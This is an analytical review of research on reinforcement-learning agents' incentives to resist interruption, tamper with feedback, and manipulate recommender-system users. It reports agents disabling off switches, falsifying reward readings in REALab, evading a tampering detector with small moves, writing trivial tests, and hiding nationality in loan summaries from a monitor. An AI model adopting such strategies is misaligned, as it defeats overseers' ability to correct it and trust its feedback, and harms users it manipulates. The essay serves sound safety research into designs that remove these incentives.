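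One could also save the hypothesis by counting an algorithm as on-policy only if it learns from the actions the agent carries out. Virtual Sarsa would then be off-policy whenever a supervisor intervenes, and the division between on-policy and off-policy algorithms would fit all eight results in the table.

The evidence on virtual Sarsa is also the least clear. In the off-switch game, some of its runs fluctuated between pressing the button and leaving it alone. Langlois and Everitt attribute this to the fixed learning rate they used there. They chose a fixed rate because, with the decreasing rate their proofs assume, the agent was extremely slow to learn the disadvantage of being held in place.

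### What the diagrams contributed

Langlois and Everitt also analysed the algorithms with influence diagrams, in which the rule that modifies actions is a node. The agent has an incentive to respond to this rule only if two paths lead from the rule to the same reward, one through the agent's policy and one that bypasses it. Their diagram for Q-learning has no arrow from the rule to the executed action, so the second path is missing and the agent has no incentive to defeat the modification.

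But one has to know which diagram to draw for Q-learning, and Langlois and Everitt get theirs from a one-sentence proof. Q-learning's equation contains the rewards, the probabilities of the next state and a maximum over actions, but not the rule that modifies actions, so the solution can't depend on that rule. The diagram restates this result. They could draw only part of a diagram for empirical Sarsa, because its equations don't describe a single well-defined optimisation problem.

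The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) gives diagrams too much credit when it says that the framework and its diagrams enabled this analysis. Orseau and Armstrong had compared Q-learning with both versions of Sarsa five years earlier without drawing any diagrams.

The diagrams did more to distinguish two ways an agent can evade an override. It can steer towards situations where nobody will interfere, for example by disabling the off switch, or it can stay where it is and change its behaviour so that the supervisor lets it proceed. Langlois and Everitt mention an agent, trained by William Saunders and colleagues, that learned to fool a filter meant to block its dangerous actions.

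A change to the corridor example shows the difference. Suppose the robot can run through the corridor for a reward of 1 or walk for 0.9, and the supervisor stops it half the times it runs but never when it walks.

| Algorithm | Route | Pace in the corridor | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and virtual Sarsa | Corridor | Run | 0.5 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Detour | Would run | 0.8 |
| Evolution strategy | Corridor | Walk | 0.9 |

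Empirical Sarsa learns that the corridor leads to trouble and avoids the corridor, but it doesn't learn that walking would prevent the trouble. It assigns each reward to the action carried out, so once the robot is inside, its estimated value for running is still higher than for walking. Only the evolution strategy finds the best plan. Langlois and Everitt saw a similar three-way split in an environment they built to simulate oversight.

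This prediction is more distinctive than the one about the off switch, because neither Orseau and Armstrong nor Leike and colleagues had distinguished empirical Sarsa from a full reward maximiser. Someone could have derived it from the equations alone, but sorting paths by where they meet makes it quick to notice the two cases.

### Reward maximisers that never arrive

Langlois and Everitt present their results as evidence against the assumption, which they attribute to Omohundro, that reinforcement learning always leads to reward-maximising behaviour. The results do contradict that assumption, because the Q-learning agent had the same opportunity and reward as the evolution strategy, and after millions of steps it still left the switch alone. The results are less of a problem for Omohundro's own argument, which concerns systems that foresee the consequences of their choices and judge them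 by a goal. Q-learning doesn't fit that description because its estimates of what will happen in the corridor are wrong.

The experiment was also unlikely to fail. Langlois and Everitt had already proved what Q-learning and virtual Sarsa would converge to, and an evolution strategy that works will by design find a policy that earns more reward. If Q-learning had pressed the button, the most likely explanations would have been a bug or too little training. The result of the 2017 experiment was less certain beforehand, because the proofs don't cover deep networks. That experiment also came before anyone applied the diagrams to the problem.

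The claim that capability doesn't decide whether an agent resists interruption also dates from 2016. Orseau and Armstrong wanted a counterexample to the worry that a superintelligent agent would resist shutdown because shutdown lowers its expected reward. They took an ideal agent, uncomputable like AIXI, that can learn to behave optimally in any deterministic environment a computer program could generate. The agent goes through a list of possible environments, follows the best policy for the first one that fits its experience, and sometimes explores at random. They proved that designers could make even this agent safely interruptible, although only on average over time.

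The proof treats the override as part of the agent, so its guarantee wouldn't cover an agent that had learned to treat the button and the person pressing it as ordinary objects in its environment. Like the Q-learning robot that records its proposed actions, such an agent would count the interruptions as a drawback of using the corridor.

Conversely, a true reward maximiser can be indifferent to interruption if its designers adjust the reward. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes how to make an agent act as if an event could never happen, by giving it a fixed reward whenever the event occurs. Suppose a coin toss before each trip decides whether the supervisor would stop a robot in the corridor. Heads means the supervisor would, and the robot then receives a fixed reward c whichever way it goes. The corridor is then worth 0.5c + 0.5 ×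 1, and the detour 0.5c + 0.5 × 0.8. Even the evolution strategy would now take the corridor, as long as the robot can't influence the coin. So the learning equation can be used to predict resistance only when the reward is also specified.

The forum summary *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, which Langlois helped to correct, says that ignoring modifications makes some standard agents corrigible, meaning they let people correct them. This is true only in a limited sense, because an agent that ignores the off switch, like the TI-ignoring agent, has no reason to keep it working. Orseau and Armstrong also point out that people would want an agent to prepare for a scheduled interruption, such as a nightly shutdown, which an agent that expects no interruptions won't do.

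### Policy gradients and larger models

Policy-gradient methods adjust a policy directly, making actions more likely when they lead to high reward. Developers often use them to train language models, so their response to interruption matters. Orseau and Armstrong left the question open for these methods. Leike and colleagues tested an agent trained with one of them, A2C, and it pressed the button.

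Langlois and Everitt ran one small test of REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm. The agent chooses among three levers that pay 1, 0 and −1, but the environment is more likely to pull the levers the agent is less likely to choose. A reward maximiser should therefore make the worst lever its most likely choice. The evolution strategy did roughly that and averaged 0.55. Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa always chose the best lever, but the environment pulled it only about 2 per cent of the time, and they averaged −0.46. REINFORCE split its choices almost evenly between the best two levers and averaged −0.54, the lowest score.

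REINFORCE therefore behaved neither like a reward maximiser nor like Q-learning. Langlois and Everitt left a precise account of its behaviour to later work, so their theory does not predict whether an agent trained with REINFORCE would disable an off switch.

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, ran four language models in text versions of the 2017 games without training them on the games or telling them the rules. In the off-switch game, Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 41 on the hidden safety measure, about the maximum, while GPT-5-mini scored −18. But the Qwen model had misidentified the interruption tile, marked "I", as an item to collect. It walked onto the tile and, when the game stopped it, interpreted this as having picked the item up.

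These scores provide little evidence about the prediction, which concerns what a particular training algorithm teaches an agent about interruptions. Çağatan and Zhao later trained smaller models with reinforcement learning, but on four of the other games. A direct test would be to train the same model on the off-switch game with two different update rules.

In *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026), Conrad, Panda and colleagues applied Langlois and Everitt's model to simulated drones whose policies have memory. They studied how well a drone flies after a pilot or safety system hands back control, but didn't test whether it learns to avoid being overridden. Interruptions left less usable information about the task in the drone's memory and made later collisions more likely. Their best redesign cut those collisions by 74 per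 cent. The tabular agents of 2021 had no memory for an override to disturb, so showing that an algorithm ignores interruptions in the long run doesn't establish that a drone trained with it will fly safely after one.

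## Designs that separate feedback from the action being judged

The off-switch experiments compared existing learning algorithms. In a second group of experiments, researchers removed the causal path from an action to the assessment of that action, so that the agent would have no incentive to tamper with its feedback. If this works, the agent should still learn its task but leave its feedback alone, even when it could interfere.

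### Feedback that an action can spoil

In 2017, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues studied agents whose observed reward can differ from the true reward because it passes through a corrupted channel. Suppose an agent observes a reward of 10 whenever it stands on a certain tile. The tile may be worth 10, or it may be worth nothing and interfere with the reward sensor. An agent that gets feedback only about the tile it is standing on observes 10 in both cases, so it cannot learn which is true, however much experience it has.

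Their remedy was decoupled feedback, in which the agent receives feedback about a randomly chosen state instead of the one it is in. If the agent gets feedback about the tile while standing somewhere else, the tile can't interfere with that feedback.

The remedy doesn't work against every kind of corruption. The 2017 paper also proved that learning is impossible if the corruption can take any form. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a channel that overwrites all feedback with the same number, which leaves the agent with no information.

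The 2017 paper appeared two years before causal influence diagrams, and part of the idea dates back to at least 2014, when Paul Christiano proposed approval-directed agents. These agents learn from an overseer's opinion of possible actions, and they can query the overseer about an action other than the one they take.

### Asking about one action and taking another

Decoupled approval turns Christiano's proposal into a learning algorithm. At each step:

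1. The agent draws two actions from its policy, independently of each other.
2. It carries out the first and asks its supervisor about the second.
3. The supervisor scores the second action, taking its long-term consequences into account.
4. The agent receives the score, which the first action may have corrupted.
5. The algorithm uses the score to make the second action more or less likely in future.

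Because the score already covers later consequences, the algorithm maximises approval for the present step only. This is called myopic optimisation.

Uesato and colleagues compare decoupled approval to an agent that submits every action for approval before taking it. No action could corrupt its own score, because the supervisor would give the score first, but the supervisor would have to keep up with the agent. Decoupled approval gives similar protection without making the agent wait for approval.

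Their smallest example has two actions: a good one with a true approval of 1, and a corrupting one with a true approval of 0 that adds 10 to any score the agent receives at that step. A standard agent requests approval for the action it is taking, so it observes 1 for the good action and 10 for the corrupting one, and learns to tamper.

Suppose a decoupled agent takes the corrupting action with probability p. On average, its questions about the good action return 1 + 10p and its questions about the corrupting action return 10p, so the good action scores 1 higher for any p.

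For policy-gradient methods, the proof takes one line. Let k be the action the agent asks about, δ its true approval, c the corruption, and π(k|s) the probability that the policy chooses k in state s. The average update is proportional to

E[(δ + c) ∇log π(k|s)] = E[δ ∇log π(k|s)] + E[c] × E[∇log π(k|s)]

The corruption can be separated out because it depends on the action taken and not on k. The last factor is zero because the probabilities of all possible questions sum to 1, so an increase in some must be offset by a decrease in others. This leaves the update the agent would have received without tampering.

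The proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount to the score of every action. This fails for what Uesato and colleagues call self-aggrandising actions, which raise the score only when the question is about that same action. For example, an assistant that persuades its user to admire flattery would raise the score only for flattery. Uesato and colleagues consider the assumption too strong for many real settings, and it doesn't strictly hold in their own main experiment.

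### Apples and movable blocks

That experiment took place in REALab, a simulated 3D environment that Ramana Kumar and colleagues built in 2020 to study tampering. The agent's feedback passes through physical objects. The distance between two blocks represents the score, and the agent can push, carry or throw the blocks. Moving one block falsifies the next reading, and moving the other falsifies every later one.

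The agent's task is to collect small apples worth 1 each and then unlock a door to reach a large apple worth 10, which ends the episode. Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the observed feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
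| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| True rewards, delivered directly | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the last row had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6 per cent tampering rate roughly measures how often an agent disturbs them by accident. The policy-gradient version of decoupled approval tampered no more often.

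Decoupling accounts for 14 of the 66 percentage points by which tampering fell among the Q-learning agents. The other 52 come from the change from ordinary rewards to short-sighted approval. This split comes from the agents labelled "approval", which had the same supervisor as the decoupled agents and were equally short-sighted, but asked about the action they were taking. The short-sighted agents didn't seek out blocks, but they used one when they came across it on the way to the apples.

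Weaker optimisation doesn't explain the effect of decoupling. With both algorithms, the decoupled agent collected more apples than its counterpart and tampered less. Uesato and colleagues also ran the policy-gradient agents on 1,000 small, randomly generated problems. The decoupled agent achieved more than 80 per cent of its supervisor's return in all of them, while the ordinary approval agent did so in only 35 per cent of them. The ordinary approval agent received more observed approval on average, so it had successfully optimised the wrong objective.

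The evidence is limited because most figures in the table are averages of only two training runs, and the supervisor was a neural network trained on the true rewards, so it knew the task far better than a person might. However, the supervisor didn't penalise tampering, which makes the result more impressive. In a second REALab task, Uesato and colleagues used a supervisor trained to avoid tampering. The standard agent tampered in 68 per cent of episodes, but all the approval agents did so in only 1 to 3 per cent, with or without decoupling.

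Designers can instead leave the path in place and penalize tampering when they detect it. Uesato and colleagues trained a detector that caught every case of tampering by an agent it hadn't seen before. A new agent, trained with a penalty from this detector, learned to move each block a little at a time and tampered undetected in 46 per cent of episodes.

The older arguments predict that result and the standard agent's behaviour, since both agents maximised the feedback they observed. For decoupled approval, the older arguments give conflicting predictions. Throwing a block still raises the number that reaches the agent, so someone reasoning from Ring and Orseau's reward maximiser might expect the decoupled agent to throw it. Christiano's proposal and the 2017 paper gave reasons to expect the opposite. The experiment therefore favours one older argument over another, and its result was not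 a prediction unique to the diagrams.

### A missing path and an agent that still tampers

Uesato and colleagues knew about causal influence diagrams, and four of them had worked on 2019 papers that used the diagrams. But they chose to analyse the updates directly instead. A diagram has to start from what the agent maximises, and they argued that this can be hard to tell from an algorithm's code.

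The simplest way to decouple Q-learning is to draw the action taken and the action asked about separately, and change nothing else. The question then has no causal influence on the corruption of the feedback. Yet in an example with two available actions, this algorithm usually learned to prefer the corrupting one.

The cause is a statistical association that builds up during training. Suppose the agent chooses the corrupting action 90 per cent of the time in the first half of training and 10 per cent in the second. It asks about that action mostly in the first half, when it also takes it often and so inflates the scores. The corrupting action therefore averages 10 × (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) = 8.2. The agent asks about the good action mostly in the second half, when there is little corruption, so that action averages only 1 + 10 × (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 2.8.

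To correct for this, the algorithm gives more weight to questions it rarely asks. Both halves of training then count equally for both actions, and the averages become 6 for the good action and 5 for the corrupting one. Uesato and colleagues ran each version 100 times from random starting points. With the correction, the agent favoured the good action more than 80 per cent of the time in 98 per cent of runs. It did so in 15 per cent of runs without the correction, and in none when it asked about the action it was taking.

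The theorem about missing paths still holds, because it concerns agents that choose the best action for their utility, and the uncorrected algorithm misjudges the value of its actions. But a designer who had checked only that the question couldn't affect the corruption would have built an agent that tampers.

The answer also depends on what counts as the decision. No path leads from the choice of question through the blocks to the score, but there is a path if the decision is the whole policy, because the policy also chooses the action that moves the blocks. An evolution strategy, which compares whole policies by the total feedback they collect, should therefore learn to tamper even when the questions are decoupled. Decoupling works only with an algorithm that credits each score to the question that produced it.

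### Approval for one step at a time

In January 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind published a method that relies on short-sightedness without decoupling. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) describe it in *MONA*, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". An ordinary agent maximises the expected sum of its present and later rewards. A MONA agent maximises only

rᴵ + rᴬ

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's later prospects. The overseer has to make this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. The agent can still carry out long plans, but only if each step looks useful to the overseer.

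The method targets what Farquhar and colleagues call multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high reward for an undesired strategy that needs at least two coordinated steps. One example is tampering now to collect reward later.

Farquhar and colleagues also drew causal influence diagrams of both agents. In the ordinary reinforcement learning diagram, paths run from the present action through every later state to every later reward. In the MONA diagram, the later rewards are no longer utility nodes, so the agent has no incentive to control them or the states that lead to them. It may still have an incentive to control the present state and the overseer's approval. They write that the agents "have" the remaining incentives, but their test shows only that the diagram allows them.

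The conclusion about later rewards is sound, but it can be reached without a diagram, because an agent has no reason to increase later rewards that are not part of the sum it maximises.

### Blocking the camera

The clearest test of tampering is Camera Dropbox, which Farquhar and colleagues based on a toy model that Stuart Armstrong described in 2015. The agent moves around a four-by-four grid, earning 1 for each box it pushes into a hole and losing 0.01 for every step. Its designers want only one box in the hole, so a camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in. But the agent can push a box in front of the camera, which is input tampering, and then push both boxes into the hole.

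Suppose the honest route takes 6 steps and earns a reward of 1 − 0.06 = 0.94, while the route that blocks the camera takes 16 steps and earns 2 − 0.16 = 1.84. An ordinary agent blocks the camera because its reward is higher that way. The overseer of a MONA agent scores each move by how well an agent that pushed in only one box could do from there. A move that leaves 5 steps to the honest goal scores 0.95, and a first move towards blocking the camera, which leaves 7 steps to that goal, scores 0.93. The MONA agent therefore takes the honest route.

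*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives final rates for neural-network agents from data that the DeepMind team released. The last row of the table comes from Heath's own experiments.

| Training | Tampers | Does the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, short training | 0.0% | 11.9% |

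The first two rows show a large difference, but the agents had different information as well as different horizons. The exact approval came from a policy that already did the task properly, so it gave the MONA agent information about what its designers wanted.

A simpler version of the experiment, without neural networks, helps to separate the two. Farquhar and colleagues supplied perfect approval and varied how many steps ahead the agent looked. The fully short-sighted agent did the task as intended, while agents with a longer horizon blocked the camera. When the approval was very noisy, the agent needed a longer horizon to do well, but it still did the task without tampering over a range of horizons. With no approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task at all.

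MONA's success at the task suggests that it did not prevent tampering merely by making the agent a worse learner, and another experiment gives stronger evidence. Farquhar and colleagues started MONA training with an agent that already blocked the camera every time. If MONA only weakened learning, the agent should have kept doing this. Instead, it unlearned the habit and went on to do the task properly, in about as many training steps as a new agent needed.

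Heath's own result illustrates weak optimisation. The overseer was a pair of trained classifiers, one predicting intended behaviour and the other tampering. The best version never tampered, but it failed at the task in about 88 per cent of cases. Its training lasted 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work. Heath attributes the failures to insufficient training, and an ordinary agent trained so briefly might not have learned to block the camera either. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether a learned overseer would prevent the agent from tampering.

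Heath reran the simpler version without neural networks but took the 91.5 and 0.0 per cent figures from the original team's data, so this isn't an independent replication of the main result either.

### Easy tests and coded loan summaries

Farquhar and colleagues also trained a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, on two two-step tasks. The ordinary and MONA versions received the same rewards. In ordinary training, the reward for the second step also shaped what the model learned to do in the first, a connection that MONA removed.

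In the first task, the model wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Another language model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but its instructions did not include a criterion for how much of the problem the tests covered. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent wrote the same trivial test ten times. When asked to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent wrote a program that sorted the list. This agent had a lower observed reward than the ordinary agent but did better on a separate set of high-quality tests.

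This is less clearly tampering than blocking a camera. The agent shapes the standard it will be judged by, but its designers asked it to write the tests.

In a 2025 interview, the podcast host Daniel Filan asked David Lindner, who co-wrote *MONA*, why the MONA agent had avoided trivial tests. A trivial test can be correct, so it should score as well as a difficult one. MONA removes the extra reward for easy tests but gives the agent no reason to prefer hard ones. Lindner replied that the scoring model probably scored more thorough tests slightly higher, although nobody had told it to. He thought a human overseer would do the same. His team hadn't run the experiment with a score for correctness alone.

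Filan's objection limits what the test-writing result can show. Removing an incentive doesn't determine what an agent will do when two actions are equally good. Here, a small bias in the scoring may have decided which action the agent chose, which would make the good behaviour partly a result of the overseer's taste.

The second task used invented loan applications. The model summarised an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. In the data, nationality matched the right answer every time, while the applicant's finances matched it in only 70 per cent of cases. A right decision scored 1 point and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

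The MONA agent scored about as well as an agent could without using nationality. The ordinary agent scored higher, although a monitor found almost no references to nationality in its summaries. It had learned to convey nationality through tone, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the experimenters swapped the nationalities and changed nothing else, the ordinary agent's performance fell sharply, while the MONA agent's stayed the same.

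This agent evades a rule without touching its reward process, so the result concerns reward hacking more broadly. The monitor may also have contributed little to the concealment. In one run, the experimenters accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and the model still conveyed nationality through tone. They suspect the model tended not to mention nationality even before training.

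A variation on the loan task provides the best evidence that the source of the approval matters. Farquhar and colleagues kept the agent short-sighted but changed how they scored its summaries. A fixed copy of the model read each summary and made a decision, and the approval the agent received depended on whether that decision was right. The agent again learned to signal nationality through tone.

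Both agents looked only one step ahead, so a short horizon alone can't explain the MONA agent's good behaviour. Basing approval on a real decision restores a path from the summary through the decision to the reward. This fits the idea behind the diagrams well, but Farquhar and colleagues didn't derive it from a diagram, and a diagram could have shown only that the problem might return.

An experiment in a fourth environment was inconclusive because the ordinarily trained agents never settled on the strategy that MONA was meant to prevent. Two agents bid in a series of auctions and could have earned more by taking turns to win at very low prices. Farquhar and colleagues expected ordinary training to teach them to do this and MONA to prevent it. The ordinary agents tried several ways to coordinate, including coding information in their opening bids, but went back to bidding up to their limits,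 as the MONA agents did.

### Who had the idea first?

*MONA* describes decoupled approval as a product of causal analysis of incentives. Uesato and colleagues instead say they built on Christiano's approval-directed agents and earlier work on decoupled reinforcement learning, and their proofs use no diagrams. Armstrong and O'Rourke had proposed a related separation in 2017, in which designers would never train a question-answering system on an answer that a supervisor had read.

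MONA has a similar origin. Farquhar and colleagues say that Christiano set out a similar target in 2014, and they present their contribution as making it precise and testing it. They connect MONA to the diagrams by noting that a content-recommendation example in *Agent Incentives* is a special case of MONA with no reward from the environment. They also thank Everitt for conversations about applying the diagrams to their work. This suggests that the diagrams helped them explain the method, but not that the diagrams led to it.

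The main predictions were not new either. Armstrong's toy model already contained the camera, and the older arguments gave reason to expect that a far-sighted reward maximiser would block it. They also gave reason to expect that an agent that cared only about the present step would ignore a trick whose reward came much later. By 2020, Uesato and colleagues had seen this in trained agents. Their short-sighted agents used the blocks they came across but didn't seek them out.

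### Tampering within a single step

That earlier result also points to MONA's main weakness, which is tampering that takes only one action. Apart from its immediate reward, a MONA agent is much like the approval agents in REALab, which asked for feedback on the actions they were taking. Those agents tampered in 18 to 26 per cent of episodes on the apple task because a single action could raise their score. A short-sighted agent has less incentive to tamper in Camera Dropbox, where blocking the camera takes several moves and earns nothing until later.

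Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA can't prevent reward hacking that takes only one step. A chatbot, for example, can flatter its user in a single reply. In the programming task, the agent could also write good tests and then a program that listed the expected answers. Lindner said that this sometimes happened and that his team penalized long programs to discourage it.

The designers therefore have to choose steps small enough for the overseer to judge. This is harder when an action is a general instruction, such as telling another program to complete a project. Uesato and colleagues point out that one such action could start a long sequence of smaller ones that ends in tampering, so an agent that looks only one step ahead could still choose the whole sequence.

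The overseer's foresight is another weak point. Filan raised Richard Ngo's 2020 argument about an AI system that writes a book one paragraph at a time. The overseer reads the first paragraph, imagines the finished book and approves because it would sell well, without realising that it would be propaganda. The agent has maximised approval for a single step, but has been rewarded for a harmful long-term plan. Withholding real outcomes from the overseer can't prevent this, because the mistake is in the outcome the overseer imagines.

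Decoupling could keep the action being carried out from corrupting the overseer's answer, but it makes the overseer's job harder because they must judge actions whose results they never see. It also doesn't protect against self-aggrandising actions. Approval in these experiments came from neural networks, language models or values computed from a known solution rather than from people, so the experiments don't show whether people could give good enough feedback for either design to work.

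## User manipulation by recommender systems

A news feed or video site gets its reward from people, usually as clicks. It can get more clicks by finding posts that match a user's tastes or by changing those tastes. User tampering means changing a user's preferences or mood so that the user gives more reward.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, raised the possibility that recommender systems manipulate users in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, summarise his hypothesis that a recommender trained by reinforcement learning may choose posts partly for their long-term influence on the user, and so alter the user's interests and beliefs over time. One reason might be that people with predictable tastes are easier to recommend things to.

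The general worry predates the causal-incentive analyses. Dewey argued in 2011 that reinforcement-learning agents would alter their environments to get reward, and a recommender's environment includes its users. Hibbard warned in 2015 that an agent that learns its utility from people might increase that utility by changing the people. The application to social media is also older than the analyses. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2017 paper on social networks by Albanie, Shakespeare and Gunter for the point that systems rewarded for long-term engagement have an incentive to manipulate users.

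The causal-incentive analyses could therefore add only a more precise condition for when a recommender has an incentive to change its users.

### The path through the user's opinions

*Agent Incentives* uses a recommender as one of its two main examples. The recommender has a model of the user's original opinions and chooses a series of posts. The posts affect clicks directly, because some are more interesting to this user than others. They also influence the user's opinions, which affect clicks.

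The influenced opinions lie on a path from the decision to the utility, so the diagram allows an incentive to control them. The original opinions are not on such a path, because choosing posts can't change what the user thought beforehand. The paper suggests that emotional users may click more predictably, in which case the recommender could gain by showing posts that stir up strong emotions.

To remove the incentive, the designers can train a separate model to predict which posts the original user would click, and reward the recommender for predicted clicks instead of real ones. The recommender can then still raise its score by choosing posts that suit the user, but not by changing the user's opinions. However, if the model learns from people who have already read a run of provocative posts, its predictions will include the effect of those posts. *Agent Incentives* therefore suggests predicting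 how many clicks each post would get if the user saw it on its own.

This approach judges future posts by the user's present tastes, so it applies current-reward-function optimisation to a person. It also resembles Hibbard's proposal to judge outcomes from the perspective of people at a different time.

Kasirzadeh and Evans point out that someone who becomes interested in politics independently of the feed would still see few political posts, because the frozen model wouldn't reflect the new interest. They also explain that several other remedies for reward function tampering don't carry over to users, because those remedies assume that the reward function is uninformative, while a user's preferences help to predict which posts the user will click. In their view, user tampering isn't reward function tampering, because the recommender leaves the rule that turns clicks into reward intact and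 changes the part of the world that produces the clicks.

### Ignoring one route to reward

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) generalise the remedy to any "delicate" part of the world, meaning one that is hard to write a good reward for and easy to harm by deliberate action. Political beliefs are an example, because it may be unethical for a company to decide which beliefs its feed should promote. The designers leave the agent with no incentive to influence beliefs in any direction, instead of rewarding it for promoting the right ones.

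Let Z be the delicate part of the world and Z_a the value it would take after action a. An ordinary agent chooses the action with the highest value of

E[U(a, Z_a)]

The designers of a path-specific agent pick a default action, ā, and the agent maximises

E[U(a, Z_ā)]

The agent counts every effect of its action, except that it treats Z as developing the way it would have after the default action. The formal definition also subtracts the utility of the default action, but that amount is the same for every action a, so it doesn't affect the choice.

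Suppose a feed shows a user one post today and one tomorrow. The user clicks on gardening posts half the time and on political posts 20 per cent of the time, but seeing a political post today would raise the political click rate to 90 per cent tomorrow. The feed shows gardening posts by default.

| Posts shown | Expected clicks | Path-specific score |
|---|---|---|
| Gardening, then gardening | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 |
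| Politics, then politics | 0.2 + 0.9 = 1.1 | 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4 |

An ordinary feed that optimizes for long-term clicks shows politics, because doing so gets fewer clicks today but more tomorrow. The path-specific feed shows gardening, because it scores tomorrow's political post as if the user's tastes hadn't changed. A feed that counts only the next click also shows gardening.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the idea in a game about ice cream. The agent can take a long route, which earns 1 because the ice cream has melted by the time it arrives, or a short route, which earns 10 but has a person standing in the way. The agent can push the person into the river, which earns nothing in itself. The ordinary agent pushes the person and collects 10. The path-specific agent treats the person as still standing there and takes the long route.

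The path-specific agent does respond to the person's position. When the experimenters made it act at random a tenth of the time, it sometimes pushed the person in by accident and then took the short route. A path-specific feed could avoid the problem of the outdated model in the same way, by responding to an interest in politics that the user already has while ignoring any further interest that its own posts would create.

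Z_ā is hard to work out because nobody observes what the user would have thought after a different post. When effects unfold over several steps, no experiment can measure it without further assumptions. Farquhar and colleagues suggest simulating a trusted default policy, using a rule for how tastes usually develop, or holding tastes fixed.

"Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives" lists earlier proposals that fit the same pattern, including decoupled approval and current-reward-function optimisation. The closest is Taylor's 2016 proposal for an agent that maximises some quantity while ignoring its effects through one channel. Taylor also set that channel to the value it would have had after some natural decision, but mostly considered single-step decisions. The later paper refines this older remedy by extending it to many steps, in which delicate and ordinary parts of the world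 affect each other.

### Changing users by accident

A feed can change its users without any incentive to do so. Suppose the user in the example starts out clicking on 60 per cent of political posts, and seeing one such post still raises this to 90 per cent. The short-sighted feed now shows politics on both days, because 0.6 is more than 0.5. The path-specific feed does too, since it scores politics at 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2. All three feeds change the user equally, although the short-sighted and path-specific feeds give the change no weight.

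Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Removing the incentive makes a system safe only if the delicate part of the world is "stable", meaning that side effects are unlikely to do harm. One bad case can show that it is unstable, but they know of no way to prove that it is stable.

Kasirzadeh and Evans define user tampering in a way that separates the two kinds of change. A recommender exploits user tampering if it sometimes makes a different recommendation than the same training would have taught it to make in a world where posts had no effect on preferences. In the first version of the example, the far-sighted feed shows politics but would have shown gardening to a user with fixed tastes, so it is tampering. In the second version, it would have shown politics either way, so it isn't. Someone who measured only the user's opinions would see the same change in both.

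### When training reveals a hidden incentive

Even a far-sighted incentive may not affect what a system learns. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) call an incentive hidden when a learner behaves as if it weren't there. They asked whether changing the training method, but not the reward, could make a learner respond to a hidden incentive.

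One of their tests is a game in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the agent's current reward by 0.5 and raises its next reward by 1. Always cooperating gives an average reward of 0, compared with −0.5 for always defecting. But an agent that counts only its present reward should defect, because defecting always earns it 0.5 more on the current move.

Agents trained with REINFORCE to count only the present reward almost always defected. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a common method for tuning learning algorithms that trains many copies of an agent in parallel and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate. Each agent still learned only from its present reward, but those that had cooperated earlier were doing better, so the selection step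 favoured them.

Even without the selection step, a short-sighted objective wasn't always enough to prevent cooperation. In three of five runs, a Q-learning agent that gave no weight to future rewards cooperated 80 to 90 per cent of the time. Such an agent tends to repeat its actions, so it mostly experiences cooperation after cooperation, which gives a reward of 0, and defection after defection, which gives −0.5. Cooperation can then look as good as defection. A similar statistical association misled the uncorrected version of decoupled Q-learning.

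Krueger and colleagues distinguish their question from Everitt's work, which identifies the incentives that are present. In their game, the agent's move affects its next reward under every training method, so a diagram of the environment would be the same for all of them. Their prediction that the training method determines whether an agent manipulates is more distinctive than the claim that manipulation increases reward, but they reached it by studying the algorithms.

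They also simulated a news site where small neural networks predicted which articles users would click. The simulated users became more interested in any topic the site showed them, and returned more often if they liked what they saw. Over 20 runs, population-based training produced more accurate predictions sooner and changed users' interests faster and further.

Part of that could be a side effect of accuracy, because an accurate recommender keeps showing people their favourite topics and so strengthens those tastes. The comparison at equal accuracy is more informative. Population-based training changed users more than ordinary training did when accuracy was above about 60 per cent, and less when it was below that level.

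Farquhar and colleagues reran this simulation 100 times, changing only the score that decided which networks survived. The new score counted the clicks each network would have earned if users' tastes had not responded to its recommendations. Tastes then drifted more slowly, with little loss of accuracy. Because nothing else changed, this is good evidence that some of the original drift came from the incentive.

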